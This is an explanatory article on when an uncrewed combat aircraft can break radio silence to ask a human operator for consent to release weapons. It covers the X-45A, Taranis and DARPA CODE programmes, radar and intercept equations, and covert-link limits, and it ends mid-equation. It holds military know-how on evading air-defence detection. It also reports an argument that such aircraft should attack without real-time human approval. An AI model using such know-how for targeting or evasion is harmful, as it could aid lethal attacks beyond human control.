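# Breaking Radio Silence to Request Weapons Release near a Defended Target

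## The aircraft, the operator and the request for permission

An uncrewed combat aircraft is a jet that carries weapons but no pilot. The Italian research institute IAI distinguishes these aircraft from ordinary armed drones by their speed, more advanced weapons and low visibility to sensors, which suit them to airspace contested by enemy missiles and fighters. Staying hidden there depends partly on the aircraft's shape and partly on limiting radio transmissions, which can give away its position. But in the best-documented American and British test programmes, the aircraft needed approval by radio from a person elsewhere before it attacked. This conflict is sharpest near the target, where the aircraft's sensors usually get their best view but transmitting is most dangerous.

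The British manufacturer BAE Systems showed this scenario on three screens at the 2016 Farnborough Air Show, according to AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016). An uncrewed aircraft takes off, sends a short burst of status data to its ground station, refuels from a crewed tanker and then goes silent. Later its sensors detect surface-to-air missile sites, and its software compares their positions with data that a radar plane sent earlier. The aircraft then renews contact with the ground so that the mission commander can review the target and grant permission to attack. Crewed Typhoon fighters are also in the air, and the strike is meant to clear their way into the area. Drew Steele of BAE stressed that the details were open to debate, including whether the commander of the Typhoons might take control instead. Most of the difficulty comes from two details missing from the published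 description, the distance at which the aircraft calls the ground and the rule for what happens if the commander does not reply.

### Radio silence and the link to the operator

Emissions control means deliberately limiting an aircraft's own radio and radar transmissions, up to complete radio silence. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) from the Association of Old Crows, a professional society for electromagnetic warfare, gives the purpose as reducing the chance of detection or interference. Silence is useful against passive receivers, which the glossary describes as detecting, identifying and locating a source of radio energy without transmitting. An intercept is the detection of a transmission by an unintended receiver. Because passive receivers emit nothing, the sender gets no sign from them that an intercept has happened.

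Radio silence can be partial. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, written about ships, compares emissions control to a dimmer with many settings between fully on and fully off. It also notes that a crew without radar sees less of its surroundings, and that a crew that limits its radio loses ways to communicate. Even under the strictest setting, a silent ship can still hear a broadcast from shore, and a silent aircraft can likewise receive a message. But the aircraft cannot send a question, or confirm that an answer arrived, without breaking silence.

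The aircraft and its operator communicate in both directions over a datalink, a radio link that carries digital data such as positions, images and commands. Datalinks fail from routine causes as well as enemy action. AIN reported that the engineers who flew BAE's Taranis demonstrator had to allow for manoeuvres that would cut the line-of-sight link to the ground station. A burst is a transmission compressed into a very short time.

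Weapons release is the moment a weapon leaves the aircraft to attack a target. With many bombs and missiles, the attack cannot be called back after that. Consent is a person's permission for a particular attack, and it must come before release. The operator is the person who can grant or refuse consent, and need not be on the ground. In December 2025, an Australian MQ-28 drone's authorisation to fire came from an E-7A radar plane, and the operator gave four major commands during the flight, the last of them clearance to arm and fire, according to AeroXplorer's *Global Drone Wingman Programs Accelerate Toward Critical 2026 Milestones as Competition Intensifies*. Air forces have continued testing such "wingman" drones, which fly alongside crewed jets, in 2026. Stassis (2026) reported an American example in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*.

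### Consent, veto and prior authorisation

"Human control" of an attack can mean different things. An operator may have to consent to each attack before it proceeds. A person may instead hold a veto, in which case the attack proceeds unless they forbid it. With prior authorisation, a person gives permission before the mission, or before the aircraft goes silent, and the aircraft makes no later request.

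If the datalink fails before weapons release, an aircraft that needs the operator's consent has no permission and should not attack. An aircraft that may attack unless the operator vetoes it will go ahead, because no veto can reach it. The failure makes no difference to an aircraft with prior authorisation. A veto also saves less radio traffic than one might expect, because the aircraft still has to report what it has found and what it is about to do. Without that report, the operator has no sound basis for forbidding the attack.

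Prior authorisation is by far the oldest of these in weapons that steer themselves. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, traces "fire-and-forget" munitions back to the 1940s, including a radar-guided glide bomb that the US Navy used against ships in 1945. A person selected the target and launched the weapon, which then completed the attack alone. Prior authorisation works the same way for an aircraft that flies for hours before it attacks, but the gap between the decision and its result is much longer.

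Military writers often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", but these phrases may not make clear whether the human must approve an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes future drone wingmen whose human flight leads are "on the loop", meaning that they monitor the aircraft and direct them only when necessary. The same flight leads would still verify and consent to any use of weapons, so a person can have looser control over the flying than over the attack.

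### The exchange in order

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a newly discovered target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The request for permission comes near the middle of that sequence.

After the aircraft detects an object, its sensors must confirm what the object is and locate it precisely enough for an attack. They must also track it continuously. If the track breaks, the aircraft may have to identify the object again, or even find it again.

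The request is the message in which the aircraft asks for consent and sends supporting evidence. The request point is the place on the approach where the aircraft sends it. How much the request must contain depends on how people and software divide the work. White (2001) argued in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations* that this division dictates the amount and type of information that must pass between them, and singled out weapons-release authorisation as a case where it matters. An operator who only has to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher needs less information than one who has to judge the danger to people living nearby.

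The aircraft waits while people work on its request, and it keeps getting closer to the target unless it turns away. In the "target" step of American doctrine, staff review the likely harm to civilians, the laws of war, the commander's rules on the use of force and the no-strike list. They also choose a weapon and obtain approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps, although staff can do parts of it alongside the others. Latency is the total time from sending the request to receiving a usable answer, including human thinking time.

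The reply to the request may be yes or no, or it may never arrive. A yes has to arrive intact and refer to the right target. Under the doctrine, whoever operates the weapon should receive and understand an engagement order. A pilot in a cockpit can notice a garbled order and query it. In an uncrewed aircraft, software has to do that checking, and a query requires another transmission.

The exchange ends at the release point, the place where the aircraft must release its weapon if the attack is to go ahead. The aircraft releases if the operator consents and breaks off if the operator refuses. Its default is what it does if no answer arrives in time. Planners can also set an abort rule, a condition fixed in advance that ends the attack whatever the operator has said, such as loss of the track.

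### The X-45A tests

The clearest public record of such an exchange comes from the X-45A, an experimental jet that Boeing built for the US military. Two of them flew from Edwards Air Force Base in California. On 4 February 2005, both took off into a patrol pattern and received an alert about a target, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*. Their software worked out which aircraft had the better position, fuel load and notional weapons for the attack. That aircraft changed course, and the pilot on the ground gave consent to attack a simulated anti-aircraft site. A second simulated threat, disguised until then, appeared and the other X-45A "destroyed" it, but the account doesn't mention the pilot's consent for that attack. The centre's later note, *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021),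 says only in general terms that pilots on the ground made the higher-level decisions and the aircraft did the flying.

The pilot gave two approvals during the programme's last test, on 10 August 2005. According to Boeing (2005), the aircraft's software planned a route through an area of 30 by 60 miles, and the pilot approved the plan before the aircraft entered. Inside, they evaded a simulated pop-up threat, and the software selected which of them should attack the more important target. Once the pilot had authorised the attack, they simulated dropping weapons. According to a summary from DARPA, the US defence research agency, carried by DefenceTalk, the aircraft also determined which targets were off-limits and which had priority. The software had therefore narrowed the options considerably before the pilot authorised the attack.

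Two days later, StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2005) described the same flight differently. In its version, the aircraft planned and carried out their own attack while a pilot on the ground monitored them and "could have interrupted the operation at any time", which amounts to a veto. Boeing's version, in which the pilot had to consent, is supported by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS*, in which the pilot-operator checked the software's plan and the attack followed. Consent is the likelier reading because the builder and the official museum are better placed to know than a news digest. Still, an informed observer might not be able to tell the two apart in a smooth demonstration, because they differ only when the pilot says nothing, in which case the attack would go ahead under a veto but not under a consent requirement.

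The X-45A flights provide little evidence about radio silence. Boeing and the Air Force did not publish the pilot's response time, describe what the pilot saw, or state that either aircraft had limited its transmissions while it waited. The flights showed that software could present a proposed attack to a person and act on the reply.

### Taranis

Taranis, the British demonstrator, is a closer example of the problem because its designers meant it to operate undetected deep in hostile territory. BAE Systems' brochure *Taranis*, which predates the flight trials, describes the mission concept. The aircraft would fly along a programmed corridor to the search area and identify a target. The mission commander would verify the target and authorise a simulated weapons release. Taranis would then carry out the simulated firing and fly home.

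Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, later described the search in a London talk reported by AIN. Taranis navigated on its own inside a box of airspace while its sensor looked for objects such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. When an object matched criteria that people had set beforehand, the aircraft sent an image to the ground station. It set up an attack only if the mission commander approved. It would then report the damage, and a second attack needed new authorisation. Each approval in this concept covers one attack on one target, which makes it consent in the strict sense.

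While his team was still writing the software, BAE's project director, Christopher Allam, described in AFCEA's *Cyberjet Prepares For Smart Soaring* an aircraft that would take off, plot its course and locate its target without human interaction, and notify people on the ground only once it had reached the target. At one extreme, it could transmit only when necessary, to save bandwidth or preserve secrecy. At the other, it could stream live sensor data to the operator and ask for a decision. Transmitting only when necessary suits a stealthy aircraft, but it also means the aircraft transmits when it is at the target.

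In July 2014, BAE and the UK Ministry of Defence announced that a "cutting edge communications system" had kept Taranis in contact with its commander during the second phase of trials without revealing the aircraft's position to an enemy. The announcement survives as DefenceTalk's *Taranis UCAV Demos Stealth Capabilities In Second Phase of Flight Trials* (2014). The team had also replaced every antenna on the aircraft with a type that shows up less on radar.

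That one sentence is the only public support for the claim. The announcement gave no details of how the system worked, its range, its data capacity, or the receivers the team had used to try to detect it. Allam had declined to discuss the specifics years earlier. The speakers in London were not authorised to discuss the third phase of trials, which finished in August 2015, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* says that very few scientists and engineers ever had full access to the aircraft. The trials whose location is known took place at Woomera in Australia, a range that the test team chose partly for its quiet radio environment. The claim may well be true of some link at some distance, but an outsider cannot tell whether it holds for the transmission Wiggall described, an image sent from close to a defended target.

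Neither aircraft led to a combat type that its government has acknowledged. Justin Bronk of RUSI, a London defence institute, argues in *First Flight of Russia's S-70 Okhotnik-B UCAV* that the consent model is part of the reason. He reasons that a war against a capable enemy would almost certainly bring heavy jamming, so a credible uncrewed combat aircraft must be able to select and attack targets without real-time human approval, which Western governments have been unwilling to accept in public. He adds that the targets would seldom be ambiguous, since civilians rarely operate fire-control radars. This argument is strong for a radar that is transmitting but weaker for a parked vehicle that might be a launcher. BAE Systems still promotes the consent model. Its essay *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) opens with an imagined team of drones that finds its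 target, selects the platform for the strike and then stops for a person to make the next decision. The essay does not mention what the drones transmit while they wait.

### Targets known before take-off

Many attacks need no request for permission. If planners know about a bunker three days ahead, staff can study it, check it against the no-strike list, estimate the harm to people nearby and choose the weapon before takeoff. The U.S. Air Force calls this deliberate targeting and normally plans it 72 to 96 hours ahead. Once commanders have approved the mission, the authority to attack normally passes to whoever operates the weapon system. An uncrewed aircraft on such a mission could fly under prior authorisation and never transmit.

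Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late to be included in the plan. Under the doctrine, the operator may need to be "cleared to target" by a controller, for instance in a radar plane or with troops on the ground, because someone still has to establish the target's identity or check other restrictions. The standard example is a missile launcher that moved overnight. No one could have approved an attack on it at its new position beforehand, because no one knew where it was.

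An attack requires a request for permission when the case for it rests on something that can change, or come to light, after a person's last chance to look, such as whether a bus is crossing a targeted bridge. The U.S. Air Force warns against assuming that fixed targets need no request and mobile ones do. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets, and a building can stay off the target list until a particular person or piece of equipment arrives there.

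The doctrine also allows a middle course, in which commanders give an aircrew the authority to attack along with criteria that the crew must judge to be met before release. If nobody is aboard, either software makes that judgement, which amounts to prior authorisation with conditions, or the aircraft has to call someone. Whether law or policy, such as the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, requires the call is a separate question from whether the aircraft can make it without being found.

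### An illustrative mission

The following mission is invented to illustrate the timing, and its figures describe no real aircraft, weapon or air defence. An uncrewed aircraft flies straight towards a possible mobile missile launcher at a constant 250 metres per second, or 900 kilometres an hour, a little below the X-45A's cruising speed of about 610 miles per hour. The release point is 20 km from the target, and the aircraft can send its request at 150, 60 or 30 km.

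The time available is the distance from the request point to the release point divided by the aircraft's speed. For instance, if the aircraft makes the request at 60 km, it has 40 km to fly before release, which takes 160 seconds at 250 metres per second.

| Illustrative request point (distance from target) | Distance left to the release point | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 130 km | 520 seconds |
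| 60 km | 40 km | 160 seconds |
| 30 km | 10 km | 40 seconds |

The total latency of the request, the operator's decision and the reply has to fit within the time in the last column. That time shrinks faster than the distance. In this illustrative mission, a request at 30 km is made at one fifth the distance of a request at 150 km but leaves only one thirteenth of the time, because the last 20 km can't be used for waiting.

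## How exposure and knowledge change as the aircraft approaches

As the aircraft moves through the three request points in the illustrative mission, less time remains, defenders can detect it more easily, and its sensors can show the operator more of the target and the people around it. How quickly the danger grows depends on whether the defenders are detecting the aircraft's echo or its transmissions.

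### Echoes and transmissions

Defenders can detect an aircraft by radio in two ways. A radar transmits a signal and picks up the faint echo from the aircraft, which radio silence does not weaken. A passive receiver picks up the aircraft's own transmissions, even if its shape reflects little radar. In clear weather, heat sensors and cameras can also find an aircraft, whether or not it is keeping radio silence.

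Both radio signals weaken with distance because they spread out. *The Radar Range Equation*, a US Air Force Academy reading for cadets, calculates the echo's strength by treating the outward and return trips separately. A radar of power P, with an antenna of gain G, produces a power density of PG/4πR² at distance R. Gain is the factor by which an antenna strengthens a signal in its chosen direction, and 4πR² is the area of the sphere over which the signal has spread. The aircraft scatters part of this power, and the echo spreads over a second sphere on its way back.

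The strength of the scattering depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, written σ. Knott, in *Radar Handbook, Second Edition*, defines this as the area of the outline of a metal sphere that would give the same echo. If one antenna both sends and receives, and λ is the wavelength, the two legs combine into:

Echo power = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

A transmission from the aircraft makes only one trip. If the aircraft transmits power p, with gain g in the direction of a receiver whose own antenna has gain Gᵣ, the receiver picks up:

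Intercepted power = p g Gᵣ λ² / ((4π)² R²)

Under ideal conditions, halving the distance makes an intercepted signal four times stronger and an echo sixteen times stronger. TU Berlin's *The Radar Equation* divides the echo by a further factor for losses in the air and in the equipment.

A radar detects the aircraft once the echo exceeds the weakest signal it can pick out of the noise. Detection range varies with the fourth root of the other terms in the radar equation, including the radar's power and the aircraft's radar cross-section, so engineers must multiply the power by 16 to double the range. USAFA calculates that a thousandfold cut in radar cross-section shortens the detection range by a factor of only about 5.6. A 10,000-fold cut shortens it to a tenth.

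For the illustrative mission, suppose a radar beside the target could detect an ordinary jet, with a cross-section of 10 square metres, at 400 km. The same radar would detect the uncrewed aircraft, with an assumed cross-section of 0.001 square metres, at 40 km.

The range at which a receiver can intercept a transmission varies with the square root of the power sent towards it. Reducing that power a hundredfold cuts the intercept range to a tenth.

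### The signals at each request point

The table below applies both rules to the illustrative mission, with the radar and the receiver beside the target. Each signal is scaled to equal 1 at 150 km.

| Illustrative distance from target | Intercepted signal | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 1 | 1 |
| 60 km | 6.25 | 39 |
| 30 km | 25 | 625 |
| 20 km (release point) | 56 | 3,164 |

As the aircraft approaches, its radar echo grows much faster than its radio signal, but the echo starts out far weaker. If the illustrative radar transmits a megawatt through an antenna with a gain of 1,000, the power density reaching the aircraft at 30 km is about 0.09 watts per square metre. With a cross-section of 0.001 square metres, the aircraft returns an echo as strong as the signal from a transmitter of about 0.00009 watts radiating equally in all directions. A one-watt burst that the aircraft sends equally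 in all directions is about 11,000 times stronger than the echo at 30 km and about 280,000 times stronger at 150 km.

That comparison overstates the receiver's advantage because it is based only on raw power. A radar's operators know the echo's frequency and the direction in which they have pointed the antenna, and the radar can add up many pulses. Defenders trying to intercept an unknown transmission may have to search a wide range of frequencies, which lets in more noise. USAFA's *Electromagnetic Support* states that sensitivity falls about tenfold for every tenfold increase in bandwidth. The reading is about receivers that warn aircrew of enemy radars, but the rule also applies to receivers on the ground.

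USAFA's *From Radar to EW* calls the gap between one-way and two-way signals "the listener's advantage". In its example, a radar detects a stealthy bomber at tens of kilometres, while the bomber could in theory intercept the radar's signal at thousands, though the horizon limits this to a few hundred. When the aircraft sends a request, the defenders become the listeners. Their advantage is smaller because a datalink normally transmits far less power than an air defence radar, but a burst can still reveal the aircraft well before its radar echo does.

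### The band in which silence matters

Radio silence matters most when the aircraft is close enough for the defenders to intercept its transmissions but still too far away for their radar to detect it. At greater distances, the defenders would not notice a transmission anyway.

In the illustrative mission, the band's inner edge is 40 km, and its outer edge is 200 km if the defenders could intercept the aircraft's burst at up to that distance. A request at 150 or 60 km could therefore end the aircraft's concealment. At 30 km, the radar may already be tracking the aircraft, so silence is much less useful.

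The band would also disappear if the aircraft sent a hundredth as much power towards the defenders, because they could then intercept the burst only within 20 km, well inside their radar's 40 km reach. The British claim that Taranis stayed in contact without revealing its position implies that its designers had made this band very narrow or eliminated it.

Radio silence keeps some value inside 40 km, until the radar has a steady track. USAFA's *Kill Chain & the EW Framework* divides an air defence engagement into five links: detect, track, identify, engage and kill. A radar that picks up an occasional weak echo has only detected the aircraft, and its operators may dismiss the echo as noise or lose it again. Once the radar has a steady track, a burst may still help the defenders identify the aircraft, but it no longer reveals the aircraft's presence.

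If the defenders leave their radars off, there is no inner edge, and silence matters all the way to the release point. They may have good reason to leave them off, because some missiles home in on radar transmissions. *Unmanned Tactical Air Vehicles* (Lzqham and Zanker, 1997), a paper for the British government's defence research agency, counts a radar as suppressed if its crew dares not switch it on. But the crew may still have passive receivers, and an aircraft that transmits close to the target could give them a reason to switch the radar on.

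### Horizon, terrain and antenna direction

The equations apply only when there is a clear path between the aircraft and the defenders. At the frequencies that most radars and datalinks use, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. For a receiver at ground level, that distance is about 410 km when the aircraft is at 10,000 metres and about 71 km when it is at 300 metres.

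If the example aircraft flew at 300 metres, a receiver on the ground at the target could not intercept a request sent from 150 km away, however strong the signal. At 60 and 30 km, the aircraft would be within the receiver's line of sight unless hills stood in the way. A receiver on a mountain or in another aircraft would have a much longer line of sight.

The same hills and horizon also block the aircraft's own sensors. They can cut a direct link to an operator on the ground, but not a link through a satellite or high-flying relay. Lzqham and Zanker note that an aircraft sent to locate enemy radars needs a clear view of them, so it can hide behind terrain only on its way in and out. An aircraft that needs a picture of its target has the same problem.

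Antenna direction affects the signal but not the view, so two bursts of equal power from the same place can carry very different risks. The gain g in the second equation is towards the receiver, and may be very different from the gain towards the operator. If the operator is behind the aircraft and the target is ahead, a directional antenna can send most of its power away from the defenders. Real antennas also leak some power to the sides and rear, in side lobes, where a receiver gets a weaker signal. A receiver between the aircraft and the operator may get the full beam.

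### What the operator can know about the target

Most of the information the operator needs also improves as the aircraft gets closer. If each pixel of the illustrative aircraft's camera covers an angle of 10 microradians, it covers one centimetre at a distance of one kilometre. At 150 km, a pixel covers 1.5 metres, so a launcher ten metres long spans about seven pixels and a standing adult is about one pixel tall. At 30 km, the launcher spans 33 pixels and the adult is five or six pixels tall. Five pixels may be enough to show that someone is there, but not whether the person is a soldier or a farmer. Haze, cloud and vibration make these images worse at both distances.

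The camera also looks down more steeply as the aircraft approaches. From a height of 10 km, it looks down at less than 4 degrees when the target is 150 km away, and at about 18 degrees when it is 30 km away. A building ten metres high hides about 150 metres of ground behind it at the longer distance and about 30 metres at the shorter one. People in the hidden strip will not appear in the image, however good the camera is, so an operator who sees an empty street may be looking at only half of it.

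Information about a moving target also goes out of date. A truck moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) can travel 7.8 km in the 520 seconds between a request at 150 km and the release point, but only 600 metres in the 40 seconds after a request at 30 km. If it could go in any direction, the search area would be about 190 square kilometres in the first case and just over one in the second. Both areas would be smaller if the truck kept to roads.

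| Illustrative request point | Ground covered by one pixel | Ground hidden behind a 10-metre building | Truck's movement before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 km | 1.5 m | 150 m | 7.8 km |
| 60 km | 0.6 m | 60 m | 2.4 km |
| 30 km | 0.3 m | 30 m | 0.6 km |

The aircraft can keep following the truck after it sends the request, so its record of the launcher's position can stay current. But if the aircraft goes silent again, the operator's last picture is the one sent with the request, which will not show a bus that stops beside the truck a minute later. Software on board may detect the bus, but it would then have to determine whether the bus matters. The weapon's flight over the last 20 km adds more time, during which it may be impossible for anyone to change the outcome.

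Information gathered before the mission is even older. Lzqham and Zanker expected reports of where mobile air defences were to be out of date by the time an attacking force took off. They also thought that attacking a launcher in a built-up area or near friendly troops would most likely require visual confirmation. They therefore concluded that an armed uncrewed aircraft must carry a two-way datalink.

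How much the aircraft gains by getting closer depends on the sensor and the target. A passive receiver can identify a transmitting radar from far away, so at 150 km an operator may know what the radar is, though perhaps not who lives next to it. A parked launcher with its radar off gives no such signal. In their survey of sensors, Lzqham and Zanker judged that an infrared camera would find nearly all the possible targets but might not distinguish an air defence vehicle from other armoured vehicles. They thought showing a person the picture was perhaps the best way to tell them apart. Poor weather would degrade both methods.

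Imaging radar works through cloud and could let the aircraft examine the target from further away. But it has to transmit, and Lzqham and Zanker doubted that it made sense to build a very stealthy aircraft around a sensor that would reveal it. Their view of what sensors could recognise is nearly thirty years old, and imaging and recognition software have improved greatly since. Using radar still conflicts with staying silent, although designers have found ways to make radar signals harder to intercept.

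Analysts can still misread a sharp, recent image. On 29 August 2021, an American MQ-9 drone killed at least ten Afghans in Kabul, seven of them children, after analysts mistook an aid worker for an imminent terrorist threat. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Hoehn, Sayler and DeVine, 2022), a report for the US Congress, says the man had been driving colleagues to and from work and loading water canisters into his vehicle. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said "We did not have the luxury of developing pattern of life", meaning a picture of someone's normal routine built up through long observation.

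The MQ-9 could watch its target without flying through a working air defence, whereas an aircraft approaching a defended target at 250 metres per second has minutes at most. Flying from 150 km to 30 km makes objects five times larger in its images, but shows only eight minutes of what the people near the target are doing. The closer view may be enough for the operator to judge whether a vehicle is a launcher. Working out why a man is loading containers into a car may depend more on hours of earlier observation than on the last picture.

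### Whether the aircraft is most exposed when closest

An aircraft is most exposed when it is closest to the target only if the strongest defences are at the target and have a clear view of the aircraft. The aircraft must also fly straight in, so that the defences always see it from the same angle, and any burst must send the same power towards them. The illustrative mission meets these conditions, and both signals rise all the way to the release point.

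Real defences may be spread out. If the illustrative mission's main radar stands 90 km short of the target and 10 km to one side of the flight path, the aircraft, flying at a height of 10 km, passes about 14 km from the radar while still 90 km from the target. By the time the aircraft is 30 km from the target, it is about 62 km from the radar and its echo is about 360 times weaker, so the last part of its approach is safer than the middle.

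Turning can affect how easily radar detects an aircraft as much as distance does. According to IEEE's *Radar Cross-sections*, an aircraft may have a cross-section a thousand times larger from the side than from the front. If that ratio held for the illustrative aircraft, the radar that detects it head-on at 40 km could detect it from the side at about 225 km. An aircraft that turned sideways at 60 km to wait for an answer could be easier to detect than one that flew straight on to 30 km. The ratio varies with the aircraft and the radar's frequency, so these figures only indicate how large the effect could be.

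The defenders' competence matters too. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan used armed drones and other weapons to attack Armenia's air defences at close quarters, and Armenia reportedly lost 60 surface-to-air missile systems within two weeks. Barrie, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy*, attribute these losses partly to poor coordination and to Armenia's apparent trouble identifying and tracking drones by radar. They could not establish how much Azerbaijani jamming contributed. Azerbaijan also lost at least 22 drones. Barrie and colleagues warn that drones built for counter-insurgency are far less suited to a war between major powers.

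The decision about when to transmit depends more on the exposure the burst adds than on total exposure. In the illustrative mission, the aircraft is in more danger at 30 km than at 60 km, but a burst at 60 km may do more harm because the radar has not yet found the aircraft. A signal intercepted at 150 km is 25 times weaker than one intercepted at 30 km, but it gives the defenders 520 seconds to respond before the aircraft reaches its release point, compared with 40 seconds at 30 km.

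## What a request must say and what one burst gives away

The more data a request contains, the longer the aircraft must transmit, the more power it needs, or both. A picture that lets the operator check the software's identification of a launcher may contain two thousand times as much data as a code that only reports the identification.

### Four possible requests

In the illustrative mission, the aircraft could send a coded message, a track report, a still image or live video. A coded message of 200 bits can hold the target's position to within 10 metres in a 100-kilometre square (27 bits), the time to the second (17), a target type from a list of 256 (8), the software's confidence as a percentage (7) and a request number (16). That leaves 125 bits for correcting errors and proving the message is genuine. A track report of 2,000 bits could add twenty earlier positions with their times,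 the target's speed and the likely size of the errors. The still image would take 400,000 bits (50 kilobytes), and the video would take 2 megabits per second.

| Illustrative request | Size | Time at 50 kilobits per second | Time at 5 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded message | 200 bits | 4 milliseconds | 0.04 milliseconds |
| Track report | 2,000 bits | 40 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
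| Still image | 400,000 bits | 8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Live video | 2 million bits for each second of video | Link too slow | 0.4 seconds for each second of video |

The slower link would need forty times its capacity to carry the video. The faster link could carry it, but the aircraft would have to transmit 40 per cent of the time while the operator watched.

These times leave out the signal that a receiver needs to lock on to a transmission. If that signal takes as long to send as 200 bits, it doubles the transmission time of the coded message but makes no noticeable difference to that of the image.

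### Why a faster burst needs more power

Sending the image a hundred times faster cuts the transmission from 8 seconds to 0.08 seconds, but takes a hundred times the power. The operator's receiver picks up noise along with the signal, and it can decode a bit reliably only if enough energy arrives with that bit to stand out. For a given distance, antenna and coding method, the energy needed per bit stays the same. Power is energy per second, so:

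Transmit power = energy per bit × bits per second

Suppose the illustrative aircraft needs 20 microjoules per bit to reach the operator. It must then transmit at 1 watt to send 50,000 bits per second, or at 100 watts to send 5 million. At either speed, the image takes 8 joules and the coded message 0.004 joules.

Whether the faster burst is easier to detect depends on the defenders' receiver. A receiver that responds to peak power could detect the 100-watt burst from ten times as far away, because intercept range varies with the square root of power. However, a burst sent a hundred times faster normally occupies about a hundred times the bandwidth, so a narrowband receiver would get no stronger a signal than before, and for a much shorter time.

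A third type of receiver covers the whole band and adds up everything that arrives during the message. It collects the same signal energy from both bursts and the same amount of noise, because the faster burst's wider band offsets its shorter duration. Sending the message faster therefore makes no difference against this receiver.

Short bursts are most useful against a receiver that searches one channel at a time. Suppose a receiver steps through 100 channels, spending 10 milliseconds on each, so it returns to each channel once a second. It is certain to catch an 8-second transmission on one of those channels, but has only a 1.4 per cent chance of catching a 4-millisecond one. A receiver that listened to all 100 channels at once would catch both.

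### What each request lets the operator judge

The coded message gives the software's conclusion, such as "launcher, 94 per cent" with a position. The operator can check that position against the no-strike list, the locations of friendly troops and any other reports. But the operator can't check whether the object is a launcher, because the message would look the same if the software had mistaken a crane for one.

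The code is more useful to an operator who already has other evidence. If a satellite photographed the same spot an hour ago, 27 bits of position are enough to find the right part of the photograph. An operator with no other source can only decide whether to trust the software, and could have decided that before take-off.

A track report shows how the object has moved. Twenty positions could reveal that a supposed launcher has been stopping every few hundred metres along a residential street, as a delivery lorry might. They could also show that the software lost the object for a minute and then treated the next vehicle it detected as the same one. But the positions still come from the software, and they include nothing about people nearby unless the software detected them.

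An image lets the operator disagree with the software about what the object is, but the software's cropping determines how much of the surroundings the operator sees. If compression reduces each pixel to about one bit, the illustrative 50-kilobyte image has about 630 pixels on each side, and from 30 km it covers a square about 190 metres across. A crop of 100 by 100 pixels would need only 10,000 bits, which the slower link could send in 0.2 seconds. The launcher would look just as sharp, but the picture would cover a square only 30 metres across and might leave out the house next door. Cropping therefore saves most of the transmission time but can remove evidence about civilians.

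Live video would show changes after the first picture, such as a bus pulling up beside the launcher, but the aircraft would have to keep transmitting during the part of the flight when silence may matter most. Lzqham and Zanker thought a two-way link carrying sensor data was necessary, which suggests that a code alone would not have met their requirement. Even with better recognition software, there is still a reason to send sensor data, because the operator can't check the software's answer from a code.

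### DARPA's CODE programme

A request can be shorter if more of the work is done on the aircraft. DARPA pursued this in Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme to write software for existing uncrewed aircraft. DARPA wanted the software to withstand limited bandwidth and interrupted communications (DARPA, 2015), and planned for one person to command a team of aircraft as it searched for, identified and engaged targets (DARPA, 2016).

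DARPA (2018) described a test with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones standing in for strike aircraft. A human mission commander gave them their objectives, and they worked together without further direction. Scott Wierzbanowski, the programme manager, said the tests built on earlier work on "low bandwidth collaborative sensing and on-board planning". He also said the aircraft had lost both communications and GPS for extended periods. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Demonstrates UAS Autonomy and Collaboration* (2018) reports that when links failed, the aircraft continued to pursue the mission's objectives "without live human direction".

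In February 2019, six RQ-23 Tigershark drones flew the CODE programme's final demonstration at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA (2019) reported that the drones achieved their objectives with communications down and GPS unavailable, and that the programme would pass to the US Navy. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA tests CODE program for collaborative autonomous systems*, as many as 14 simulated aircraft flew alongside them, and Raytheon supplied the software.

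The tests are good evidence that a team of aircraft can search and coordinate with little or no human contact. They are much weaker evidence about whether an aircraft can send a request without being detected, because coping with a lost link is a different problem from concealing a working one. An aircraft that is being jammed can transmit freely, but one that is hiding can't, even on a perfect link. The phrase "without live human direction" also doesn't specify whether the aircraft could have attacked without consent. Software that needs little data to coordinate a search may still have to send an image when a person wants to check the target.

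### The square-root law

Encryption hides the contents of a message but not the fact that someone is transmitting. To hide that too, the sender needs a signal that looks like ordinary noise to the defenders. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) works out how much a sender can transmit this way. AWGN stands for additive white Gaussian noise, the standard model of random noise in a receiver.

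They measured the opportunity to transmit in channel uses, which are slots in which the sender can transmit a single value. The number of channel uses, n, grows with both time and bandwidth. A signal 10 megahertz wide has about 20 million per second. Their result, the square-root law, is that the number of bits a sender can transmit without detection grows only with the square root of n, so four times as many channel uses allow only twice as many bits.

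*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains this with a defender who measures the total power over all n channel uses. When nobody is transmitting, the total averages n times the noise power, but it varies randomly by an amount proportional to √n. Similarly, 100 coin tosses typically give 50 heads, give or take 5, and 10,000 tosses give 5,000, give or take 50. The sender's signal goes unnoticed only if it adds less than this random variation, so its total energy can grow only with √n. At such low power, the number of bits the intended receiver can decode is proportional to the energy, so it also grows with √n.

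More formally, let α be the probability that the defender raises a false alarm when nobody is transmitting, and β the probability of missing a real transmission. A defender who ignores the receiver and guesses has α + β = 1. Bash and colleagues required the best possible detector to do hardly better than this:

α + β ≥ 1 − ε

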